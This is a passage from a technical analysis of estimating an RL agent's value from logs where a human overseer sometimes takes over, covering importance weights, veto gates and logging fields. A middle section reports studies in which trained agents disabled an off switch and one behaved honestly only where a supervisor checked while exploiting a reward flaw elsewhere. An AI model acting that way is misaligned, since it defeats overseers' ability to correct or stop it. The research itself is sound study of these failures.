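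The restarted records estimate the agent's value from the logged states, many of which it reached only with human help. They do not by themselves give its value from the usual start. In simulations by Keogh and colleagues, the restarted trials tended to have less extreme weights and gave more precise estimates at most follow-up times, though in some scenarios their estimates were less precise at later times.

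### The mixture weight

The flag weight is 0 for every human action, even one the agent would also have taken. If a lift has the same consequences whoever performs it, a human's lift is evidence about the agent's lifts. The mixture weight π_A(a|s)/μ(a|s), introduced with the tilted card, uses this evidence.

The two weights are closely related. Given that action a occurred in state s, the probability that the agent was in control is its share of the mixture:

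P(G = 0 | s, a) = (1 − g(s)) π_A(a|s) / μ(a|s)

The flag weight is 1/(1 − g(s)) with this probability and 0 otherwise, so its mean given s and a is

E[w | s, a] = P(G = 0 | s, a) / (1 − g(s)) = π_A(a|s) / μ(a|s)

The mixture weight, written w̄, is therefore the flag weight averaged over who might have taken the action.

Averaging cannot increase the variance. Let Y be the outcome, and suppose that it depends on the state and the action but not on who acted. Then knowing Y does not change the probability that the agent was in control, and the mean of wY given s, a and Y is w̄Y. A standard identity, the law of total variance, splits the variance of any quantity into the variance of its conditional mean and the average variance around that mean:

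Var(wY) = Var(w̄Y) + E[Y² Var(w | s, a)]

The last term is an average of squares times variances and cannot be negative, so Var(w̄Y) ≤ Var(wY). Both weights have the same mean, so the mixture estimate is also unbiased. Rowland and colleagues prove the general result for any importance weight replaced by a suitable conditional mean.

The size of the gain follows from the two values that w can take:

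Var(w | s, a) = w̄ (1/(1 − g) − w̄)

This is 0 if g = 0 or if the human never takes the action, because in the second case w̄ = 1/(1 − g). Otherwise the human's actions contribute to it.

As an example, let g = 0.3 in a state with two actions:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent policy, π_A | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Human policy, π_H | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Logged frequency, μ | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Flag weight if the agent acted | 1.43 | 1.43 |
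| Flag weight if the human acted | 0 | 0 |
| Mixture weight | 1.36 | 0.49 |

The mean squared weight measures how unevenly the weights spread over the data; it is 1 when all weights are 1. It is 0.7 × (1/0.7)² = 1.43 for the flag weight and 0.8²/0.59 + 0.2²/0.41 = 1.18 for the mixture weight. About three quarters of the difference comes from action 2, which the agent rarely takes and the human usually does.

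Over ten independent steps, the mean squares multiply, giving 1.43¹⁰, or about 35, for the flag weight and 1.18¹⁰, or about 5.3, for the mixture weight (from unrounded figures). Of 1,000 such episodes, only about 28 contain no takeover, and each has a flag weight of about 35. Dividing the number of episodes by the mean squared weight, a common rule of thumb for effective sample size, gives 28 for the flag weight and 187 for the mixture weight.

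The gain is smaller in the tilted-card log. With g = 0.25, the variance of a single weighted outcome is 0.38 with the flag and 0.23 with the mixture. For 100 episodes, the standard errors are 0.062 and 0.048, and the true value is 0.42.

Both weights have high variance when takeovers are frequent and episodes are long. At the same settings, the mean square of the mixture weight would be nearly 19 million after 100 steps. The problem is much smaller when takeovers are rare; with g = 0.02 throughout, the flag weight's mean square is only 7.5 after 100 steps. Liu and colleagues show that under mild conditions the variance of ordinary importance sampling grows exponentially with the number of steps.

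They also analyse an alternative that averages further. It replaces the product of ratios for the reward at step t with the product's mean given s_t and a_t. This mean equals the probability of reaching that state and action at step t under the target policy, divided by the same probability under the behaviour policy. Under some conditions, the variance then grows only with the square of the number of steps. The gate now affects the estimate only through how often the log visits each state and action, but the analyst has to estimate the ratio. Even with the exact ratio, this version can have a higher variance than the others in short problems. In another of their two-step examples, the variance is 0.23 for ordinary importance sampling, 0.27 for the per-decision version and 0.32 for this version.

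Replacing the flag with the mixture avoids that problem when the gate depends only on the state. The flags at different steps are then independent given all the states and actions of an episode, so the conditional mean of the product of the flag-based weights is the product of the mixture weights. The variance cannot increase, because the replacement takes the conditional mean of the whole estimate rather than a different conditional mean for each reward.

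Persistent control breaks this independence. Suppose the agent always pushes, the operator pushes 10% of the time, and the takeover and hand-back probabilities are still 0.05 and 0.2. Starting from agent control, the mean squared flag weight over two steps is 1.108. Adding the previous controller m to the state and multiplying π_A(a|s)/μ(a|s, m) over the steps also gives an unbiased estimate, but its mean squared weight is slightly higher, at 1.110. The variance guarantee applies instead to the conditional mean of the flag weight given both actions. This is the probability of the two pushes under the agent alone, divided by their probability in the log. The denominator sums over the possible controllers at each step, giving 0.95 × 0.955 + 0.005 × 0.28 = 0.909, and the mean squared weight is 1.101.

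### What the mixture weight costs

The flag weight requires only g and the record of who acted, so it can be used even when the agent's policy is a program that produces actions without reporting their probabilities. The mixture weight requires both π_A and π_H(a|s), the probability that this operator would choose this action. For a robot arm, π_H is a density over continuous movements that someone must estimate from the operator's behaviour.

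The mixture weights also require that outcomes depend on the action and not on who took it. Suppose the log records both the agent's and the operator's corrections as "lift", but the operator lifts more gently and succeeds 98% of the time, compared with 90% for the agent. Of the 40 lifts in the tilted-card log, the agent's 15 bring 13.5 successes and the operator's 25 bring 24.5. With the mixture weights, the estimate is (18 × 4/3 + 38 × 1/2)/100 = 0.43 instead of 0.42. The flag weight still gives 0.42, since it uses none of the operator's lifts. The same problem arises when a takeover disturbs the agent's memory, as in the drone simulations of Conrad and colleagues, because the same action then leads to a different future. Recording the action in more detail removes the first error, and adding the disturbed memory to the state removes the second.

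If outcomes depend only on the state and action, the record of who acted may have no further use, judging by a result on a related problem. *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies* (Kallus, Saito and Uehara, 2020) studies data from several policies, each of which produces a dataset of fixed size. The policy behind each record corresponds to the controller in the takeover setting. Kallus et al. consider a large class of unbiased estimators whose weights may depend on which policy produced the record. They find that the one with the lowest variance does not use this information and weights by the mixture probability instead. It also subtracts a prediction of the reward, as doubly robust estimators do.

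Without the prediction, one can weight each dataset by its own policy and combine the results according to their precision. Which method has the lower variance then depends on the problem. The main analysis covers single decisions with the same mix of policies in every state, whereas an overseer takes over more often in some states than in others. The comparison between the flag and mixture weights does not need that restriction, because the proof works state by state.

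### A new agent under the same overseer

An engineer with a log from an old agent may want to know how a new one would do with the same person watching. Now the target also contains takeovers. Let π_B be the new agent's policy, and let the gate depend only on the state. For a step under agent control, the ratio of target to logged probability is

(1 − g(s)) π_B(a|s) / [(1 − g(s)) π_A(a|s)] = π_B(a|s) / π_A(a|s)

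For a step under human control, the importance ratio is g(s) π_H(a|s) / [g(s) π_H(a|s)] = 1. The gate and the human policy cancel because, like the environment's probabilities, they stay the same. Calculating the ratios therefore takes only the switch flags and the two agents' action probabilities, which a computer can supply.

For instance, if the new agent pushes a tilted card 20% of the time and lifts it 80%, the old agent's pushes get the weight 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, its lifts get 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the human's steps get 1. In the 100 logged episodes, the old agent's pushes led to 18 successes, its lifts to 13.5 and the human's lifts to 22.5. The estimate is (18 × 0.25 + 13.5 × 4 + 22.5)/100 = 0.81. A direct calculation gives the same value: 0.75 × (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.81. To estimate the value of the new agent acting alone, each agent step also needs the flag weight, so g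 enters the estimate again: (4.5 + 54) × 4/3 / 100 = 0.78.

The cancellation also holds for gates that depend on the previous controller or on the logged history, provided the overseer would respond to the same history in the same way. It fails when the gate depends on the agent's proposals. In the veto example, a new agent that made risky proposals 5% of the time instead of 20% would lower the takeover probability from 0.22 to 0.0925. The factor 1 − v(s,a) cancels on the agent's own steps, but each human step must be weighted by 0.0925/0.22 = 0.42, which requires the veto probabilities to compute.

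If the log contains the proposed action, applying the ratio π_B/π_A to the proposal makes the veto cancel again. Human steps that followed a risky proposal get a weight of 0.05/0.2 = 0.25, and those that followed a safe one get 0.95/0.8 = 1.19, which average to the same 0.42. Without the switch flag, the numerator and denominator of the ratio are both mixtures, and g does not cancel.

The cancellation also fails if the overseer's behaviour changes. An operator who comes to trust the new agent may step in less often in the same states, and the old agent's log contains no information about this.

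### Learning rules that never use the takeover probability

Q-learning and Sarsa need no importance weights because each update covers a single step. An n-step update sums n rewards before using an estimated value, and Rowland and colleagues weight it by the product of π/μ over steps 1 to n − 1. Step 0 needs no ratio because the update concerns the action that occurred there, so a three-step update has two ratios. Retrace and V-trace cap the ratios to limit variance, but they still need μ for updates over several steps.

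A single-step rule still depends on which action is assumed in the next state, and that choice determines whether takeovers affect the result. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt work out the consequences for the modified-action decision process. They call the agent's own policy the virtual policy and the distribution of executed actions the empirical policy, which is μ for a takeover gate.

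Consider an action that leads to the tilted card, with no immediate reward and γ = 1. At the tilted card, pushing has value 0.3 and lifting 0.9. The target for the earlier action depends on the rule:

| Rule | Assumed next action | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman optimality | the best one | 0.9 |
| Virtual policy value | drawn from π_A | 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42 |
| Empirical policy value | drawn from μ | 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.54 |

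Q-learning aims to satisfy the Bellman optimality condition. Langlois and Everitt show that the solution to this condition in the modified environment is the optimal policy and value function of the environment without modifications. This follows because the equations do not contain P_A, the function that determines the executed actions. Their result extends Orseau and Armstrong's from interruptions to any modification that depends on the agent's policy, including a veto.

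Virtual Sarsa, Orseau and Armstrong's variant of Sarsa, uses the virtual rule. For a fixed π_A, the rule estimates the value of the agent acting alone, without g or π_H. If the policy also improves until it always takes the action with the highest estimate, the solution is again the unmodified optimum, as in Q-learning. An earlier experimental study by Leike and colleagues had attributed the difference between Sarsa and Q-learning to on-policy versus off-policy learning. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample to that explanation because it reaches the same solution as Q-learning while being on-policy, in the sense that its updates use the agent's current policy.

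Ordinary Sarsa uses the empirical rule, which for a fixed policy gives the value of following the mixture. It needs no estimate of g, because takeovers occur in the data at their natural rate, but g still affects the result. An agent that then picks the action with the highest such value allows for takeovers at later steps but ignores the chance of one at the current step. This combination may have no stable solution. Langlois and Everitt construct an environment in which the overseer replaces action 3 with action 2 only if the policy chooses action 3 with certainty. Action 3 therefore has the highest estimated value until the policy always chooses it.

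Reward maximisation here means searching over whole policies and keeping those that earn the most, as evolution strategies do. The search uses only the total reward, which includes the effects of the overseer's interference, so it finds the best policy for the modified environment, including ways of avoiding the overseer.

Their experiments show these differences in a small task. The agent chooses between doing a job in simulation and in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the other one. In reality, completing the job pays 2 and exploiting a flaw in the reward pays 3; in simulation the figures are 0 and 1. Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the simulated policy exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real job, which costs 3. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. The expected rewards follow from the stated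 payoffs:

| Algorithm | Choice | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploit | exploit | −2.6 |
| Ordinary (empirical) Sarsa | simulation | exploit | exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | reality | complete | exploit | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and completed the job honestly would earn 1.8. The evolution strategy earned more by behaving well only where the supervisor checked. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable here despite their low reward, because their attempts to exploit the flaw are obvious to the supervisor. This supervisor's gate depends on the policy's behaviour in another state, so no function g(s) or v(s,a) describes it for all policies.

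Ignoring modifications is not always desirable. In another task, the agent can drink whisky on its way to a goal, which earns a small reward but makes most of its later actions random. Agents trained with Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, while those trained with ordinary Sarsa and the evolution strategy did not. But in a task with an off switch, the ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategy agents learned to disable the switch, while the Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa agents left it alone.

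A designer can choose between these behaviours by deciding which action the algorithm records. If the designer treats the whisky's effect as part of the environment, the algorithm records the action the agent intended, and Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky. This works only if the modification depends on the policy only through its choice in the current state.

The takeover probability g can enter Q-learning by accident if the software stores the agent's proposed action even when the human acted. At the tilted card, pushing succeeds with probability 0.3 and lifting with probability 0.9. The overseer takes over 25% of the time and always lifts, so a stored "push" succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.45. If the overseer vetoed every push, that probability would be 0.9, and the agent would learn that pushing is as good as lifting. Takeovers don't affect the Q-values only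 if the software stores each outcome with the action that was executed.

### States in which the overseer always takes over

All of these methods need g to be below 1 wherever the agent's action must be evaluated. If the overseer always intervenes in some state, the flag weight has a zero denominator. Similarly, Al Tawil and colleagues note that the method would have been useless in their trial if every patient whose disease progressed had switched. Values of g close to 1 are also a problem, since at g = 0.99 each agent-controlled step counts as 100 steps.

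The mixture weight can avoid this problem because it requires only that every action the agent might take has some probability under μ, and the human may supply that probability. Kallus and colleagues distinguish this weaker condition from requiring each logging policy to cover the target policy's actions on its own. An operator who always takes over at a tilted card but sometimes pushes still provides data on pushing, as long as the outcome does not depend on who pushes.

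Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa need the log to cover the actions too, and Orseau and Armstrong cap interruptions to ensure this. If nobody ever pushes a tilted card, the table entry for pushing keeps its initial value. If that value was 1, Q-learning will rate the tilted card as a certain success and favour the actions that lead to it.

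## What the log records about the switch

The flag weight, the mixture weight and the weights for a veto each require different fields in the log. Robotics teams usually decide what to save with training in mind, and estimating a value can take more. These fields matter most:

| Field | What it makes computable |
|---|---|
| Executed action | The logged action frequencies μ, by counting |
| Switch flag | The gate g, the flag weight and the human policy π_H |
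| Proposed action | The veto probability v, by counting |
| Agent's action probabilities | The mixture weight, and the ratio between an old agent and a new one |
| Agent version | The action probabilities at any past step, if someone saved the program |
| Overseer identity | A separate g and π_H for each person |

The log should record the command that reached the robot as the executed action. On the humanoid robot in *ROVE* (2026), a filter smooths the commands at the moment of takeover so that the joints do not jump. During that short time, the robot follows neither the agent's command nor exactly the operator's.

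The flag is a single bit, and analysts have to know whether 1 means human or agent control. *HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) trains a simulated car under a human who can take the wheel. Its text defines the flag as 1 under human control, but one of its formulas pairs 1 with the agent's action. Anyone who used that formula to decode a log would read a takeover rate of 5% as 95% and give the human's steps a weight of 20.

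Comparing the agent's proposed actions on takeover steps with those on other steps shows whether the overseer reacts to them. If the gate depends only on the state, the proposals in any given state have the same distribution on both kinds of step. Suppose instead that 20% of the proposals in a state are risky, and the overseer vetoes 90% of the risky ones and 5% of the safe ones. Risky actions then make up 82% (0.18/0.22) of the proposals that led to a takeover and 2.6% of the others.

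The agent's version matters because the agent keeps changing. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the robot receives new network parameters after every episode, so a run of 200 episodes can contain 200 slightly different agents. The agent samples its actions around the network's output with a fixed standard deviation of 0.05, so anyone who saved the parameters can recompute the action probabilities later. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) adds a learned correction to the output of a frozen network, so only the correction has to be saved as it changes.

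Using the wrong version of the agent can go unnoticed. Suppose an old agent, acting alone, pushed tilted cards 80% of the time, and the current one pushes them 20% of the time. If an engineer evaluates the current agent and also uses it to compute the denominators, every weight equals 1, and the estimate is the old agent's value, 0.42, instead of the current agent's, 0.78.

Overseers differ too. Zhao and colleagues found that a skilled operator needed 99 steps on average to push a T-shaped object into place, while one prone to mistakes needed 125. Huang and colleagues note that experts may also differ in when they take over. This doesn't harm the paper's aim of safe training, but it does introduce error into products of gate probabilities, because averaging over a cautious and a relaxed operator causes the same error as averaging over stalled and progressing attempts.

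### What published systems store

In *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025), a robot learns by imitation from a person who can take over at any step. *OHP-RL* (2026) treats each override as evidence that the person prefers one action to another. In *CIDER* (2026), a robot learns in one physical scenario after another. These three and the systems already introduced use a wide range of record formats. Here d marks success or the end of an attempt.

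| Source | Stored for a step | How to tell who acted |
|---|---|---|
| Korkmaz and Bıyık | s, a_r, a_h, s′ | a_h exists only after a takeover |
| Huang and colleagues | s, a_AV, a_human, I, s′ | flag I |
| Zhao and colleagues | s, a, I, r, d, s′ | flag I |
| *OHP-RL* | s, a, r, d, s′; after an override s, a_p, a_w, r, d, s′ | a_w, the rejected proposal, exists only after an override |
| Luo and colleagues | a transition; human steps go into two buffers | whether a step has a copy in the second buffer |
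| *CIDER* | s, a, r, s′, all in one buffer | no marker in the tuple |

The two formats without a reward come from methods that learn without one. They contain enough to estimate the gate but not a return, and Korkmaz and Bıyık's also includes the robot's proposal at every step. Zhao and colleagues' tuple includes a reward and supports the flag weight, but it lacks the proposal, which matters if the operator was vetoing actions. None of the tuples lists an episode or step number, so an analyst who needs the previous controller, m, has to rely on the order of the buffer.

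*OHP-RL* comes closest to a complete record, but if the policy is uninitialised, the software draws the rejected action from a uniform distribution. An analyst who counted those draws as proposals would estimate the veto probabilities partly from actions that no agent proposed.

Sampling from separate buffers can also distort the estimate of the gate. Luo and colleagues put human corrections in both a demonstration buffer and a general buffer, and the agent's own steps only in the general one. Each training batch takes half its steps from each buffer. If the human controlled 20% of the steps in the general buffer, human steps make up 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60% of the batch. The gate estimate must therefore come from the general buffer. It must also exclude the 20 to 30 full demonstrations that Luo and colleagues collect before training, because the person was always going to be in control during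 those.

Iavorskaia and colleagues use the same two-buffer scheme but subtract a penalty from the reward for each of the last few steps before a takeover, with smaller penalties for earlier steps. If, for example, the penalty is 0.1 for the last step and halves with each step back, the penalties for three steps total 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.175. An attempt that succeeds after one takeover then has a total reward of 0.825 instead of 1, without discounting. If the log kept only the adjusted rewards, a weighted average would estimate a mixture of task success and the overseer's habits. The log should therefore store the unadjusted reward in its own field.

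### Estimating μ when nobody recorded the flag

A log in *CIDER*'s format mixes agent steps, corrections and demonstrations without labels, but the action frequencies can still be counted. If 59 of 100 visits to a state show action 1 and 41 show action 2, then μ = (0.59, 0.41). With π_A = (0.8, 0.2), the mixture weights π_A/μ are again 1.36 and 0.49. Computing them does not require the gate g or the human policy π_H, so neither is needed to estimate the value of the agent acting alone, as long as outcomes do not depend on who acts.

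Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Infinite-horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation with Multiple Behavior Policies*, develop this idea into a method they call the estimated mixture policy, or EMP. Several unknown policies produced the data, and the records do not show which policy produced which step. The aim is the average reward per step that a target policy π would earn in the long run. Let w_j be policy j's share of the data and d_j(s) the fraction of its time that it spends in state s. The mixed policy is

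π₀(a|s) = Σ w_j d_j(s) π_j(a|s) / Σ w_j d_j(s), summed over the policies j

The mixed policy's probability of action a in state s equals the frequency of a among all records in s. For example, two policies each supply half the data. One visits a state 10% of the time and pushes there with probability 0.8, and the other visits it 30% of the time and pushes with probability 0.4. The mixed policy pushes with probability (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4)/(0.5 × 0.4) = 0.5, which is closer to the second policy's 0.4 because that policy visits the state more often.

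Chen and colleagues prove that the average reward of π is

R = E[ω(s) π(a|s)/π₀(a|s) r(s,a)]

where the expectation runs over the pooled log and ω(s) is the ratio of the time π would spend in s to the time the log spends there. They find ω from a balance condition: in the long run, the weighted arrivals in each state must equal its weighted share of time,

ω(s′) d₀(s′) = Σ d₀(s) π₀(a|s) P(s′|s,a) ω(s) π(a|s)/π₀(a|s), summed over s and a

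where d₀ is the distribution of states in the log. The method first estimates π₀ from the pooled records and then searches for the ω that best satisfies this condition.

They prove that, for large samples and under mild conditions, the estimated π₀ gives an error in ω no larger than the exact π₀ would. Suppose, for example, that the true pushing probability is 0.6, but the log contains 65 pushes in 100 visits. For a target that pushes 80% of the time, the exact probability gives 65 × 0.8/0.6 ≈ 87 weighted pushes, and the estimated one gives 65 × 0.8/0.65 = 80. The estimate matches the target's expected 80 pushes because it has the same sampling error as the data, so the two errors cancel.

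Pooling also has a link to multiple importance sampling, which keeps the labels. Here the analyst gives each record from policy j a share h_j, and for any given state and action the shares of all the policies add up to 1. One choice, the balance heuristic, sets the share equal to the probability that such a record came from policy j:

h_j(s,a) = w_j d_j(s) π_j(a|s) / Σ w_k d_k(s) π_k(a|s), summed over the policies k

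Multiplying this by the ordinary weight for data from policy j, d_π(s) π(a|s)/(d_j(s) π_j(a|s)), and dividing by w_j to allow for the number of records gives

d_π(s) π(a|s) / Σ w_k d_k(s) π_k(a|s) = ω(s) π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)

where d_π is the distribution of states under the target policy. The label j has disappeared, and what remains is EMP's weight. (Chen and colleagues write the shares as functions of the state alone, but the cancellation needs the action as well.)

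They also state that the balance heuristic has the lowest variance of all possible shares, but this cannot hold in general. If the weighted rewards in one policy's data were all equal, an estimate from those data alone would have no variance, and mixing in the other policies' data would usually add some. Elsewhere they call the weighting near-optimal, which is the safer description.

The experiments used three small discrete tasks, including a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid, and one continuous task, balancing a pendulum. With several behaviour policies, EMP had a lower error than multiple importance sampling with the balance heuristic. It also did better than splitting the data by policy, running EMP on each part and averaging the results with equal weights. Versions that estimated the policies had lower error than versions that used the exact probabilities. With enough data, however, a variant that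 used the policy labels to give more weight to policies resembling the target did better than plain EMP.

### From hidden policies to hidden controllers

In all these experiments, each behaviour policy ran by itself, and the theory assumes that the records from policy j come from the states that policy j visits when it runs alone. Human-controlled steps in a takeover log do not fit this assumption. If an operator takes over when a card tilts, the operator's records will contain many tilted cards, even though the operator might almost never tilt one when running the arm alone.

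The formula for the average reward still holds if we replace d_j with the distribution of states at the steps each controller handled. If f is the human's share of all steps and d_H(s) is the distribution of states on those steps, then f d_H(s)/d₀(s) is the fraction of visits to s with the human in control, which is g(s). For example, if a log of 1,000 steps has 100 steps at tilted cards, and the human controls 40 steps, 25 of them at tilted cards, then f = 0.04, d_H = 25/40 and d₀ = 0.1, which gives 0.04 × 0.625/0.1 = 0.25. The mixed policy π₀ is therefore the usual mixture μ, and the proof depends only on the joint frequency of states and actions in the pooled log.

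The stricter balance condition requires the states in the s′ column of the log to have the same distribution as the states in the s column. This holds in a continuous log, except at the two ends, because the next state of one step is the current state of the following one, provided that resets between attempts count as transitions. It fails within the human's steps alone, since they tend to start at a tilted card and end at a straight one. EMP therefore works on a pooled takeover log, but using the flag to separate the human's steps from the agent's and running EMP on each set would give wrong ratios.

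This still holds when the gate depends on the previous controller, because EMP never multiplies action probabilities over many steps. But EMP requires the log to include each action the agent would take, in every state where the agent would take it.

It also needs a model of μ that can have two peaks. Suppose that in some state the agent's command has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05, the operator's has mean 0.5 and the same standard deviation, and the operator controls 20% of steps. The correct weight for the agent's typical command is about 1/0.8 = 1.25. A single Gaussian fitted to the pooled commands has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.21. Its density at 0 is too low by a factor of almost four, which raises the weight to 4.6.

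### Why the gate stays hidden

Counting recovers μ but not the gate. With π_A = (0.8, 0.2) and μ = (0.59, 0.41), a gate of g = 0.30 and a human policy of (0.1, 0.9) fit exactly:

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59

So do g = 0.42 and a human policy of (0.3, 0.7):

0.58 × 0.8 + 0.42 × 0.3 = 0.59

More data would not help to choose between them, since both predict the same frequencies.

To find every gate that fits, solve the mixture for the human policy:

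π_H(a|s) = [μ(a|s) − (1 − g) π_A(a|s)] / g

For any g above 0, these values add up to 1. The only remaining requirement is that none of them is negative, so μ(a|s) ≥ (1 − g) π_A(a|s) for every action. Dividing by π_A and rearranging gives

g ≥ 1 − min μ(a|s)/π_A(a|s), the minimum over actions that the agent takes

Here the ratios are 0.59/0.8 = 0.7375 and 0.41/0.2 = 2.05, so g is at least 0.2625. If g = 0.2625, the human always takes action 2. If g = 1, the human takes every action and follows μ. Any gate from 0.2625 to 1 is consistent with the log. The lower bound also equals 1 minus the reciprocal of the largest mixture weight, which is about 1.36.

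Substituting the true mixture for μ shows how far the bound falls short:

1 − min μ/π_A = g (1 − min π_H/π_A)

With g = 0.3 and π_H = (0.1, 0.9), the smallest ratio π_H/π_A is 0.125, so the bound is 0.3 × (1 − 0.125) = 0.2625. The bound is exact only if the agent sometimes takes an action that the human never takes. The tilted card met this condition because the operator always lifted, so the bound there is the true gate, 1 − 0.6/0.8 = 0.25. If the human acts exactly as the agent does, the bound is 0.

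Statisticians call this problem mixture proportion estimation: estimating the share of a known component from a sample of a two-component mixture. Here π_A is the known component and 1 − g is its share. The data determine only the largest share π_A could have. Identifying the actual share requires an assumption, often called irreducibility, that the unknown component, here the human's behaviour, is not itself a mixture that includes π_A. This is plausible when people take over to do something different, but less so when they take over out of caution and then continue as the agent would have done.

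How much the ambiguity matters depends on the question. If action 1 succeeds 30% of the time and action 2 succeeds 90%, like pushing and lifting a tilted card, the old agent alone still has the value 0.42, and the gate plays no part. A new agent with π_B = (0.2, 0.8) under the same overseer would take action 1 with probability

(1 − g) π_B + g π_H = μ + (1 − g)(π_B − π_A) = 0.59 − 0.6 (1 − g)

Its success rate with that overseer would be 0.80 if g = 0.30 and 0.75 if g = 0.42. Over all the gates that fit, the rate ranges from 0.55 to 0.81.

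### Information that can narrow it down

A log from two agent versions can identify the gate without a flag, if it records the version and if the overseer treats both alike. Let the second version take action 1 with probability 0.4 instead of 0.8, under the same gate of 0.3 and the same human. Its logged frequency is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.31. The human's contribution cancels in the difference between the versions:

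0.59 − 0.31 = (1 − g)(0.8 − 0.4), so 1 − g = 0.28/0.4 = 0.7

The calculation depends entirely on the assumption about the overseer. If the overseer trusted the second version more and took over on only 10% of its steps, its frequency would be 0.37. The same calculation would then give g = 0.45, which is wrong for both versions.

This method requires the version labels. Without them, the analyst can still use the pooled frequencies in the mixture weight for any target whose probabilities the analyst can compute, since EMP was designed for hidden labels. The flag weight corrects for the gate but not for the mixture of versions. If half the steps came from an agent that pushes 80% of the time and half from one that pushes 20%, the flag weight would estimate the value of an agent that pushes half the time. That value is 0.6, while the two agents have values of 0.42 and 0.78.

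The timing of actions is another clue to who took them. In the options model from reinforcement learning, hidden sub-policies, called options, take turns to act, each with its own rule for stopping. A takeover log without a flag has this form, with the agent and the human as the two options and the hand-back as a stopping rule. Researchers usually fit such models by expectation maximisation. Given a guess at g and π_H, this method computes for each logged action the probability that the human took it, g π_H(a|s)/μ(a|s), with μ calculated from the guess. It then re-estimates g and π_H from those probabilities and repeats both steps.

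This procedure has the same ambiguity when applied to single steps. In the example, starting from g = 0.5 and π_H = (0.5, 0.5), it settles at g = 0.53 and π_H = (0.41, 0.59). Starting from g = 0.2 and π_H = (0.1, 0.9), it settles at g = 0.28 and π_H = (0.06, 0.94). Both results reproduce the logged frequencies, so the starting guess alone determines which one the procedure reaches.

Persistent control removes the ambiguity, because it makes neighbouring actions resemble each other. Suppose the robot stays in one state for many steps, the takeover probability is p, the hand-back probability is q and the human's share is f = p/(p + q). Record 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2, and let c_k be the covariance between records k steps apart. If the actions are independent once the controller is fixed, then

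c_k = f (1 − f) (π_A(1) − π_H(1))² (1 − p − q)^k

The switch's persistence, which made products of average gates fail, lets the analyst identify the human's share f. With p = 0.075, q = 0.175 and the original policies, f is 0.3, and the observable covariances are c₁ = 0.0772 and c₂ = 0.0579. The ratio c₁²/c₂ = 0.103 equals f(1 − f)(π_A(1) − π_H(1))², and the mean gives f(π_A(1) − π_H(1)) = 0.8 − 0.59 = 0.21. Dividing 0.103 by 0.21² gives (1 − f)/f = 2.33, which recovers f = 0.3.

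The derivation fails if the agent's own actions are correlated over time. The policy in *ROVE* predicts actions in chunks, and the actions within a chunk tend to be correlated even without a takeover. A model with hidden controllers would attribute part of that correlation to a human.

### Missing proposals under a veto

If the overseer vetoes proposals, a log may have the flag but lack the proposals on human-controlled steps. The agent's probabilities can stand in for them, because rearranging the veto formula for the agent's executed actions gives

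v(s,a) = 1 − P(G = 0, a|s) / π_A(a|s)

In the veto example, this gives 1 − 0.02/0.2 = 0.9 for risky actions and 1 − 0.76/0.8 = 0.05 for safe ones, which are the true veto rates.

If the log has neither proposals nor probabilities, the takeover flag is not enough to determine the importance weights. Suppose an agent proposes risky actions only 2% of the time, and its overseer never vetoes them but vetoes 22% of safe ones. The log could show the same executed actions and the same number of takeovers if the agent proposed risky actions more often and the overseer vetoed most of them. The weight on a risky step is 1 in the first case and 10 in the second.

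Using probabilities from the wrong version of the agent causes a similar error. Suppose training has cut risky proposals to 5% since the log was recorded. If an analyst applies the current agent's probabilities to the old log, the formula gives a veto rate of 1 − 0.02/0.05 = 0.6 for risky proposals and 1 − 0.76/0.95 = 0.2 for safe ones. The overseer would look more lenient towards risky proposals than they were, and four times as strict towards safe ones.

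## When the overseer knows more than the log

Even a complete log omits some things the overseer perceives. A person standing beside a robot arm may notice a bent pin in the slot or hear a motor straining, while the cameras record a card in its usual position. If such signs prompt takeovers, the agent's own steps come mostly from the safe moments. The weights from the earlier sections cannot correct for this, because they treat all steps in the same logged state alike.

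### What ignorability requires

*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2019) defines the standard condition, sequential ignorability, in terms of potential outcomes. Potential outcomes are the states and rewards that would follow each possible sequence of actions, including sequences nobody took. A policy satisfies the condition if, at every step, its choice is independent of all the potential outcomes given the logged history.

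For a takeover rule, the choice at step t is the gate, G_t. Let H_t be everything in the log up to that choice: the states, the actions, who had control and, if the overseer can see it, the agent's proposed action. Let Y_t be the return that would follow if the agent kept control until the end of the episode, whether or not it did. For estimating the value of the agent acting alone with the flag weight, it is enough that

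P(G_t = 1 | H_t, Y_t) = P(G_t = 1 | H_t) at every step t

The condition is that, given the log, knowing how the agent would have fared does not help predict the takeover. It does not involve how well the human would do, so an operator who steps in more often on days when their hand is steady does not violate it, provided that the steadiness is unrelated to the agent's prospects. Methods that also learn from the human's steps, such as those using the mixture weight, need the fuller condition, which covers the human's performance too.

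For a single decision in one logged state, a short formula shows which causes of takeover do damage. Let u stand for whatever the overseer knows and the log omits, g(u) for the takeover probability given u, y(u) for the agent's expected return given u, and ḡ for the average takeover probability. The flag-weighted estimate is the average of (1 − g(u)) y(u) divided by 1 − ḡ. Splitting that average into a product of averages and a covariance gives

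estimate − true value = −Cov(g(u), y(u)) / (1 − ḡ)

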